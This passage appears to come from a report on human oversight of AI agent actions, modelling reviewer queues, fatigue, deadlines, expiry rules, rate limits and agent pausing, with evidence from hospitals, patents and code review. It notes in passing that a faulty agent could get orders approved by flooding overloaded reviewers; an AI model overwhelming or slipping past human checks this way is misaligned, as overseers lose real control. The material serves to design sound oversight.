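| 6 minutes | 80% | 97.3% | 78% | 79.9% | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 74% | 99.9% | 74% | 94.0% | 69% |
| 4 minutes | 66% | 100% | 66% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 3 minutes | 55% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 55% |

At 95 actions an hour, cutting the average review from six minutes to five brings coverage close to 100% but lowers effective coverage from 78% to 74%. The team was missing only 2.7% of actions at six minutes, so it had little to gain from working faster. At 125 actions an hour, the same cut raises effective coverage, because a fifth of actions were expiring unreviewed. Cutting reviews to three minutes lets the overloaded team review everything, but its effective coverage is then lower than it was at six minutes.

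Hurrying during an overload helps less if reviewers catch no faults in the first few minutes of a review. If they spent the first three minutes opening records and reading the background, a five-minute review would catch 66% of faults instead of 74%, and effective coverage at 125 an hour would fall from 64% to 62%.

Effective coverage also accounts for reviews that start in time but finish too late for a reversal, which happens less often when reviews are short. Suppose review times are exponential and the catch rate depends only on their average. With 95 items arriving an hour, the ten reviewers would then catch 67% of faults early enough to undo them if reviews averaged six minutes, 70% at five minutes and 65% at four. So a small increase in speed may be worthwhile even on an ordinary day. An operator can't find the best pace from coverage alone, because coverage keeps rising as reviews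 get shorter.

### How missed errors return as work

Bartolucci and Vivo use a similar curve in their model of people checking AI-generated work. After a review of length *s*, the chance that an error remains is

p(s) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κs).

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before any review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review reduces the chance of an error by less than the minute before.

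An error that reviewers miss may return to them as a complaint, an audit or a repair. If repairs take an average of m hours, each item requires s + p(s)m hours of human time in total.

This extra work can overload a team that appears to have enough capacity. Suppose 5% of the 95 hourly actions are wrong, reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, and each missed error takes an hour to fix. That adds 0.95 repairs an hour, almost full-time work for one person. The offered load rises from 9.5 reviewers to 10.45, which is more than a team of ten can handle. If another department did the repairs, the review queue would look fine, but the organisation would still be doing the work. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that moving rework outside the measured workflow makes AI assistance look cheaper than it is.

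### When less work per task means longer waits

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a person takes an hour on average to do a task unaided. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour checking, and 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the check and needs repair. The average time falls to 0.85 hours, but the times become much more uneven, with the variance divided by the squared mean rising from 0.10 to 1.25.

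By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, uneven service times lengthen the wait. Let τ be the average human time per task, v the variance ratio and ρ the utilisation, with subscript A for AI-assisted work and H for unaided work. AI shortens the average wait only if

(1 + v_A)/(1 + v_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H).

The left side is 2.05 in the example. If the team would be busy half the time without AI, the right side is 1.59, and AI lengthens the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. If it would be busy 90% of the time, the right side is 3.25, and AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three. The two sides are equal at 76% utilisation, so AI lengthens waits for teams less busy than that, even though it saves them work, and shortens waits for busier teams.

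The model exaggerates this effect if repairs come back later, because it adds each repair to the original task as if someone did both in one sitting, which produces a few very long jobs. If each repair instead joins the queue as a separate job, the same figures give roughly equal waits with and without AI when the unaided team would be busy 52% of the time, and waits are shorter with AI above that level. The model also treats the whole team as one server, has no deadlines, and uses illustrative parameters.

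AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if it reduces total human time, including time spent on repairs. In the example, a task takes 85% as long with AI as without it, so a team with 10% more work than it can do unaided would have to use AI for more than 61% of tasks to keep up. With 20% more work, even using AI for every task would not be enough.

### Why a busy reviewer may sensibly check less

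Bartolucci and Vivo then let reviewers choose how long to check each draft. A reviewer glances at it and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. An error that gets through costs H. Reviewer time has a price θ per hour, which reflects how much an extra hour of checking delays everyone else in the queue. With p∞ set to zero, the reviewer minimises

θs + Hπe^(−κs).

The first term grows with the length of the review and the second shrinks. The best review time is

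s = (1/κ) × ln(κHπ/θ),

or zero if π is below θ/(κH). When the queue gets busier, θ rises. Reviewers then skip more drafts and spend less time on the ones they do check.

Bartolucci and Vivo set κ and H to 2 in their calibration and compare an ordinary mix of drafts with a riskier mix that arrives at the same rate. The riskier drafts need more checking and repair, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62% and θ from 0.43 to 1.32.

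| Chance of an error in the draft | Review time, ordinary mix | Review time, riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 minutes | None |
| 60% | 52 minutes | 18 minutes |

A draft with a 30% chance of error gets a half-hour check in the first case and none in the second. In this model, the difference comes from reviewers making a reasonable trade-off between the current draft and those waiting, not from fatigue or carelessness.

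The rule leaves out part of the benefit of checking. It values review time at θ, which reflects congestion, but keeps the loss from a missed error, H, fixed, even though repairs use the same scarce reviewer time. Repairs average 1.5 hours in the calibration. If the reviewer also valued repair time at θ, and θ itself did not change, the minimum risk worth checking would rise from 8% to 17% instead of from 11% to 33%, so the draft with a 30% chance of error would still get a check. When errors return to the same team, congestion is a weaker reason to skip reviews than the paper suggests.

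Wang and Rachev's threshold also rises with the backlog, but software applies it and records which actions it kept out of the queue. When reviewers raise their own threshold, an approval after a five-second glance looks the same in the log as one after a proper check, and recorded coverage may even improve. To detect this, an operator would have to look at how long reviewers spend on each action as the backlog grows.

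### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue. A program scores each action that a coding agent proposes, and sends those above a threshold to a person for approval before they run. The person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

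reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity)).

If the threshold is low, the program sends the reviewer so many actions that they get tired, but if it is high, the program lets dangerous actions run without asking. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions and measured the share of dangerous ones that got through, either because the reviewer was tired or because the program didn't ask.

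| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking the person about every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% at the best threshold.

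Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, so the simulation can't establish that real reviewers behave this way. One author labelled the 125 actions by hand and chose many of them to be difficult. Three AI personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The simulation also models approval before execution, not review afterwards.

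Sending fewer actions to review helps because the program can hold back the safe ones. In this formula, a later review never makes an earlier one worse, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions. If the actions came in random order and the program dropped 36% of them at random, the share of dangerous actions let through would rise from about 52% to 59%. This result therefore doesn't justify cutting reviews when an operator has a poor risk score. The 52% for full review is lower than Turan's 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions came relatively late in the list, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

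If the curve with a capacity of 25 applied to the running example, a person doing ten reviews an hour would start to tire after two and a half hours, and their reliability would fall to the 20% floor after six and a half. Their reliability would average 65% over an eight-hour shift and 94% over a four-hour one. With 97.3% coverage, effective coverage would be about 63% with the long shifts and 91% with the short ones, but the short shifts would need twice as many people. The formula doesn't account for recovery during breaks, so the real benefit of shorter shifts could be smaller.

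### What happened in hospitals

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, used records from a large US teaching hospital to test whether staff change speed under load. They studied about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients between wards, and 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients admitted between 2003 and 2006. For each trip or admission, they measured the current load and "overwork", meaning how far the load had exceeded its usual level over the preceding hours or days.

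| | Porters | Surgery unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 12.6 minutes per trip | 13 days in hospital |
| Effect of higher current load | 20% more load, trips about 3% shorter | 10% more load, stays about 20% shorter |
| Period used to measure overwork | 4 hours | 7 days |
| Effect of earlier overwork | 10 points above usual, trips 0.9% longer | 1 point above usual, stays 2% longer |

People sped up when it was busy but slowed down after it had been busy for a while. In a review team, the slowdown would come when a long rush had already built up a backlog. A 6% slowdown would reduce the ten reviewers' capacity from 100 reviews an hour to 94, below the 95 that arrive.

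Quality also suffered when the surgery unit's load had run ten percentage points above usual for a week. The risk of dying in hospital was then about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 90% for the increase in the odds of death. Current load had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, but it led to earlier discharge. Each day of early discharge raised the odds of death in the following month by 14%, from a base risk below 1%.

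These are observational results from one hospital. Kc and Terwiesch controlled for patients' medical risk and the type of operation, but they had no daily staffing records for the surgery unit. They also studied the porters because a shorter hospital stay reflects pressure for beds as well as faster work.

A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that the speed-up has a limit. As occupancy rose, patients' stays first became longer, then shorter, and then longer again at the highest levels, where staff could no longer compensate by working harder. The study estimated that adding flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months. Hurrying through a surge may likewise stop working for a review team when its backlog is largest.

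Busy people may also finish on time by leaving out detail. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012) studied the trauma department of a large urban hospital in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*. The more work the discharging doctor had, the fewer patients the hospital classified as high-severity, a status that brings it a higher payment. The patients still went home, so counting discharges would not have revealed the problem.

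### Deadlines and the time allowed for a review

In an overload, most reviews start just before the usable window closes. If people are less careful when a deadline is close, those reviews will catch fewer faults than the same reviews done earlier.

Drug approvals offer some evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up just before those dates. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare.

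FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal the same year. Another possible explanation is that difficult cases take longer to decide and so end up near the deadline. In that case, the drugs might have been riskier from the start, whether or not anyone rushed. Comparing early and late reviews in a review queue would raise the same problem, unless the operator randomly assigned actions to early or late review.

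Patent examination gives a cleaner comparison because the same examiner works under different time allowances. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed US patent examiners through promotions, each of which typically cut the time allowed per application by 10 to 15%. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality. A promotion also brings experience and less supervision, so the shorter time allowance may not explain the whole change.

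Patent examiners work for hours on each application and drug reviewers for months, so neither study shows how many more faults a person misses in a five-minute check than in a six-minute one. But both suggest that an organisation can meet its deadlines and still make worse decisions.

### Code review as AI writes more of the code

Software teams face a similar problem when AI agents write code faster than people can check it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed others there in July and August 2026, receiving 2,590 usable responses.

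Many of the survey questions asked developers to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Share reporting it | Share reporting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Code changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster is more frequent | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
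| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |

Among developers, 47% said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common. Reviewers also reported giving more of their attention to design and purpose, which interviewees attributed partly to AI handling small errors. Reading each line less thoroughly may not be a loss if a tool has already checked it.

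Most respondents (82%) had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because a heavy load drives people to try it. Checking the AI's comments also takes effort, and 54% said the comments missed something important at least half the time.

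The survey measured what developers at one company believed about their own work, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Self-reports can't show how many more bugs got through, but the pattern fits the earlier models, in which people under load spend less time on each item. The strategy that developers most often rated among the two most helpful was having authors check their own code before requesting review, which reduces the work that reaches the queue.

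Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written code. Respondents were willing to spend time on such code if the change was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions about it and maintain it. This is a selective rule like the one in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, except that reviewers judge how much work a change will cause them as well as how risky it is.

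Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If reviews in the running example took 11.8% longer, the ten reviewers could complete only 89 an hour, so 95 an hour would overload them. More rounds may not take proportionally more time, but a planner who relied on review times from before the agents arrived could easily underestimate the load.

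Telemetry from software vendors supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) repeats a finding from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Among more than 10,000 developers, 98% more merged code changes coincided with 91% more review time. If "review time" means total human attention, reviewers spent about 4% less time on each change. But it could also mean how long each change waited for approval, which would be little evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed it.

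### Measuring the catch rate

An operator can measure the effect of workload directly by planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The operator inserts harmless but deliberately wrong actions into the queue at random times and records how many the reviewers catch, along with the backlog and how long each reviewer has been working.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 80% in quiet periods to 65% in busy ones, an operator needs to plant about 140 errors in each. Planting one an hour would add about 1% to the ten reviewers' workload and take 35 eight-hour days if busy and quiet periods were equally common. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the measured catch rate and any estimate of effective coverage that uses it will be too high.

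## What to do when the window closes without a review

At 95 actions an hour with a discard rule, about 2.6 actions an hour expire before any of the ten reviewers can start on them. At 125 actions an hour, the number expiring rises to 25 an hour. The operator needs a rule for handling these actions, and can prevent some from expiring by limiting how fast agents act.

### Four expiry rules

The operator can let an expired action stand, undo it automatically, extend its window or pass it to a faster check.

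An automatic undo can start later than a review, because it doesn't need the six minutes that a person takes. In the running example, the reversal window is 20 minutes and a reversal takes four, so the system can wait until minute 16 to start the undo. A review would have to start by minute 10, which leaves the six minutes between then and minute 16 for a faster check.

A rule that undoes every action not approved by minute 16 also undoes actions that are still under review. About 84% of actions get a review that finishes in time, so the system would undo the other 16%, or about 15 an hour. Reviewers would not have started on only 2.6 of those.

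An operator can extend the window only if the action's effects can be delayed, for example if a supplier agrees not to ship yet. Extending every usable window from 10 minutes to 20 would cut the miss share from 2.7% to 0.9% at 95 actions an hour. At 125 an hour, the miss share would stay at about 20% because the team could still review only 100. Faulty actions would also stay in force for longer.

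### When undoing is the better choice

Let p be the probability that an expired action is faulty. Let H be the harm that undoing it would avoid if it is faulty, and B the benefit that undoing it would lose if it is sound. Letting the action stand costs pH on average, and undoing it costs (1 − p)B. Undoing is better when

pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B + H).

If the reversal itself costs K whether or not the action was faulty, K adds to the right-hand side of the first inequality.

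Suppose 5% of an agent's supplier orders are wrong. A wrong order costs €2,000 if it stands, and cancelling a sound one costs €50 in delay. Cancelling costs less on average when the probability that an order is wrong exceeds 50/2,050, or 2.4%, so the system should cancel orders still unreviewed when the window closes. The table adds a one-minute automated check that catches 70% of wrong orders and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

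| Rule for an expired order | Expected loss per order |
|---|---|
| Let it stand | €100 |
| Cancel it | €47.50 |
| Run the automated check and cancel only flagged orders | €34.75 |

A cancellation fee of €30 would raise the cost of cancelling every expired order to €77.50, which is still less than the cost of letting them stand. A fee of €60 would raise it to €107.50, and letting the orders stand would then cost less.

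The probability p has to be estimated for the actions that expire, which may differ from the average. If reviewers take the riskiest actions first, the expired ones are safer than average. But in the earlier ten-minute burst from a faulty rule, about 4% of the day's actions were wrong, compared with 86% of the expired ones. For a type of action with a break-even of 20%, an operator using the daily average would wrongly let the expired actions stand. The operator could instead estimate p from what reviewers have found in the same agent's work over the last few minutes.

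### SARC's denial by default

In Besanson's SARC architecture, an approval request that nobody answers in time counts as refused. In the earlier example of purchase orders of €50,000 or more, the request times out after 600 seconds, which also ends the agent's run. If a manager refuses the order, the agent makes a new plan instead. If the manager changes the order, the system checks the new version against all the rules again.

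Besanson argues that approving by default would make the human check useless under load. He considers this the opposite of what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, which is that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. His sample configuration has two managers who each take six minutes per order, so together they can handle 20 an hour. If 30 large orders kept arriving every hour, about a third would time out. Under approval by default, those orders would go through unseen, and their share would grow with the load. A faulty agent could get its orders through by making too many of them. Under denial by default, the same overload would stop purchases, and the buyers would soon complain.

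Besanson's configuration assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a valid order and 50 to admitting an invalid one. With those illustrative weights, refusing orders that time out has the lower expected loss if more than one in 51 of them, or about 2%, are invalid. If only one in 200 were invalid, refusing them would have the higher expected loss. Besanson would still require refusal, because his aim is to keep a human check in place rather than to minimise expected loss.

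His simulation provides little evidence about the downside under heavy load. The simulated reviewers were busy 42% of the time, and at that level the M/M/c model implies that only about 2% of requests would time out.

Other designs for controlling agents treat timeouts similarly. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) forbids a system from treating a timeout as approval of a deferred action. It also limits how many actions can be pending in a session and refuses any beyond that limit. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or keeps it on hold.

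These rules all apply before the action runs, when refusing it leaves nothing to reverse. Undoing a completed order may mean paying a fee and explaining the change to the supplier, so automatic reversal is worthwhile only at a higher probability of fault than refusal.

### When automatic reversal does harm

Automatic reversal is common in network engineering, where a bad configuration change can lock engineers out of the device they are changing. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how engineers can apply a change provisionally on the company's routers and switches. The device restores the earlier configuration unless the engineer confirms the change within 600 seconds, and the engineer can postpone this deadline repeatedly.

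The rule suits this case because an engineer who has lost access can't confirm, so a missing confirmation is evidence of a fault. In a review queue, a missing response usually means only that the reviewers were busy.

Even on a router, the rule sometimes removes good changes. One engineer complained on a network operators' mailing list of losing changes after forgetting to confirm them. DeLong (2022) replied, in *junos config commit question*, that one command brings them back, because the device saves the configuration it has just removed. When an undone action is easy to repeat, B is small and a mistaken reversal does little damage.

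Reversing an action is more dangerous when the action was protective. Suppose an agent blocks payment cards that it believes are stolen. Leaving a card blocked by mistake costs its owner €20 in inconvenience, while unblocking a stolen one costs €500. The system should unblock an unreviewed card only if the chance that the block was a mistake exceeds 500/520, or about 96%.

Later actions may also depend on the one the system undoes. If three other orders, each worth €50, rely on the supplier order in the earlier example, cancelling a sound order loses €200 instead of €50. The break-even chance of a fault rises from 2.4% to 9.1%, so an order with a 5% chance should now stand. But a faulty order may also do more harm when other work builds on it, so the operator has to re-estimate H as well as B.

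*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a way to find which of an agent's steps depended on false information in its memory. The method graphs which steps used which information and traces everything downstream of the error. It keeps steps that have independent support and reruns only the affected steps that matter to the answer. This repairs the agent's own records but can't reverse effects outside the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's action may require coordination with the others.

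Many systems may be unable to undo an action when the window closes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Undone actions that return to the queue

An agent whose action the system has undone may try again, and the new attempt enters the queue as another arrival. Let q be the share of undone actions that agents retry. In a sustained overload, the fluid model gives λ′ − cμ expiries an hour, where λ′ is the arrival rate including retries. So

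λ′ = λ + q(λ′ − cμ), which gives λ′ = (λ − qcμ)/(1 − q).

The table applies this to the ten reviewers when agents start 125 new tasks an hour.

| Share of undone actions retried | Arrivals per hour, with retries | Actions undone per hour | Tasks reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 225 | 125 | 100 |
| All | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 100 |

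Retries make agents place and cancel more orders without helping the team review more tasks. They also distort the coverage figure. When agents retry 80% of unreviewed attempts, only 44% of attempts get a review, even though 80% of tasks eventually do.

Retries matter less when capacity is sufficient. If the base rate were 95 actions an hour and agents retried every expired action, arrivals would rise to about 99 an hour and the miss share would rise from 2.7% to about 4.4%.

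Actions that reviewers reject can also return to the queue. In SARC, an agent whose order a manager refuses makes a new plan, which may lead to another request. The rework that Bartolucci and Vivo describe also adds work to the queue, but it begins with an error that reviewers missed. Besanson recommends giving agents a summary of the rules while they plan, so that they propose fewer actions that need human review. He suggests that halving these requests can help more than adding staff when the queue is saturated.

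An operator can limit the problem by allowing one retry and requiring approval before it runs. The system should also confirm that the first attempt has been fully undone. *Always-On Agents* warns that repeating a step after a restart can duplicate irreversible actions, such as a payment.

### A rate limit that guarantees timely review

Limiting how fast agents act can prevent expiries altogether under idealised conditions. Suppose the team completes reviews at a steady rate of cμ whenever actions are waiting, all windows equal D and reviewers take the oldest action first. Every review starts in time if, over any period of length t, agents take no more than

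cμt + cμD actions.

To see why, suppose the queue was last empty t hours before a given action arrived. At most cμt + cμD actions have arrived since then, and the team has completed cμt reviews. That leaves at most cμD actions waiting, including the new one, and the team can review them all within D.

In the running example, cμD is 100 × 1/6, or 16.7. Agents can therefore take 16 actions at once from an empty queue, as long as their long-run rate stays within 100 an hour. An operator could enforce this by requiring a permit for every action, including retries. The system would issue 95 permits an hour, store at most 16, and make an agent wait if none are left. All the agents have to share the same store, because ten agents with 16 permits each could release 160 actions together.

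Naito proves a similar bound using hours of review work instead of the number of items. If the work admitted never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed amount over any run of periods, the backlog never grows by more than that amount. The burst allowance for the ten reviewers would be 100 minutes of reviewing time, enough for 33 three-minute reviews or eight twelve-minute ones. Measuring work in hours is fairer when reviews differ in length, but the system then has to predict how long each review will take before admitting the action.

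With random review times, the guarantee holds only with some probability. The sixteenth action in the queue waits for 16 reviews to finish, which takes 9.6 minutes on average when all ten reviewers are busy. If review times are exponential, the wait has a 40% chance of exceeding 10 minutes. To keep that chance below 1% for the last action in the queue, the queue could hold no more than eight actions.

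The long-run rate of actions also has to stay below the team's review capacity, or slow reviews will create a backlog that the team can't clear. If a limiter spaced 95 actions an hour evenly and no reviews were discarded, the usual approximation predicts that 16% of reviews would be late, compared with 36% for Poisson arrivals. At 80 evenly spaced actions an hour, fewer than 0.1% would be late.

### Pausing agents when the oldest action gets too old

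Instead of fixing a rate in advance, an operator can let agents work freely and pause them when the oldest waiting action reaches a certain age. The pause has to begin well before the usable window closes. When reviewers take the oldest first, everything that arrived after the oldest action is still waiting. If that action has waited *a*, the backlog is about λa, and a new action will wait λa/(cμ), or ρa. This stays within D if

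a ≤ D/ρ.

At 125 arrivals an hour, agents have to pause by the time the oldest action is eight minutes old, and at 200 an hour, by the time it is five minutes old.

How long actions have waited is a more direct warning than how many are waiting, because the operator can compare the wait with the deadline without knowing how fast the team is working. Suppose four of the ten reviewers leave for a meeting. A backlog of 12 actions, which normally means a wait of about seven minutes, now means a wait of about 12 minutes. An alarm set at 16 actions would not have gone off, but one set at a five-minute wait would have gone off when only about eight actions were waiting.

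Software engineers monitor other queues in the same way. AWS's *New Amazon CloudWatch metric for Amazon SQS* (2016) introduced a measure of the age of the oldest message in a queue, so that developers with time-sensitive work could set alarms and add processing capacity. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists failing to measure message age as a common mistake.

The age of the oldest unreviewed action rises too slowly to warn of a sudden burst. If 100 actions arrive within a minute, the oldest is only a minute old, although most will expire before review. A backlog alarm or a rate limit responds sooner. Age is also not a meaningful measure when reviewers take the newest action first. When windows differ in length, the operator should monitor the shortest time remaining instead.

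Resuming agents after a pause can cause another burst. At 125 actions an hour, a ten-minute pause leaves about 21 actions waiting to run, more than the team can review at once, so agents should restart under a rate limit.

### Capacity thresholds for reviewers

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The operator judges whether reviewers are coping by using the measures listed earlier, such as time per review and the share of planted errors caught, and by tracking how often reviewers escalate or override a decision. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

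Under the framework, each organisation sets its own numbers. If the operator limited each of the ten reviewers to eight reviews an hour, the agents could take 80 actions an hour, and the miss share with discards would be about 0.3%. The limit would also protect the quality of reviews. A rate limit based on maximum speed can't do that, and neither can an age alarm, because items don't wait long when reviewers rush.

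Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or switch the work to manual control. When one agent has started others, stopping it has to stop them too. Otherwise the agents it started can keep sending actions to the queue after the operator believes the source is off.

### Flow-by-Flow and lasting growth

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* proposal addresses growth that lasts for years. He argues that once volume persistently exceeds review capacity, approvals continue without real scrutiny. This happens when people remain accountable for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more material. Reviewers then approve items in batches or judge them by the submitter's reputation, and the institution still appears to work. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's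 total, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

His remedy is to limit what enters review without judging its content. A score estimates the work each submission requires from features a computer can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. A cap limits reviewers' total hours. For submissions above the normal limits, a verified person has to spend time, for example by waiting at an office.

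The cap protects reviewers from overload, but it doesn't stop a backlog from forming. If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the institution has to admit an ever smaller share of it. In Naito's simulation, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. If submitters learn to evade the score within about six years, the design delays overload longer than added capacity does in fewer than half of the simulated cases. Even with the design, half of the demand in a typical case exceeds capacity by year ten. These figures depend on assumed growth rates and effects, since no institution has tried the full design.

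The argument applies only partly to an organisation's own agents, because Naito limits it to systems open to outside submitters and says that added capacity may keep up where an institution controls the volume. An operator can slow its own agents directly, without a waiting office. Even in an overload of 125 actions an hour, the ten reviewers can check 80% properly if they keep their pace and the system discards the rest. Review becomes nominal if managers expect them to approve all 125.

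### What holding actions back costs

Slowing agents means delaying useful work or giving it up. Suppose agents have 125 supplier orders to place each hour, with the costs from the earlier example and a €30 cancellation fee. The team can review 100 of them. The table compares ways to handle the other 25.

| Treatment of the extra 25 orders | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Let them stand unreviewed | €2,500 |
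| Place them, then cancel them | €1,940 |
| Never place them | €1,190 |
| Add three reviewers at €40 an hour, who catch 80% of faults | €620 |

Limiting orders is better than routinely cancelling the ones reviewers won't reach, because it avoids the cancellation fee. It costs even less if the orders can wait for a quieter hour. But if each sound order were worth €200 instead of €50, giving up all 25 orders would cost €4,750, and letting them stand unreviewed would be cheaper.

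Adding reviewers is the cheapest option in both cases, but hiring and training them takes time, and a surge may be over before they can start. Naito would also object that if demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year, the team would have to grow just as fast. He recommends limiting flow only where the harm avoided over the years gained outweighs the burden on submitters and the cost of running the system, and he doesn't claim that any particular field meets this condition.
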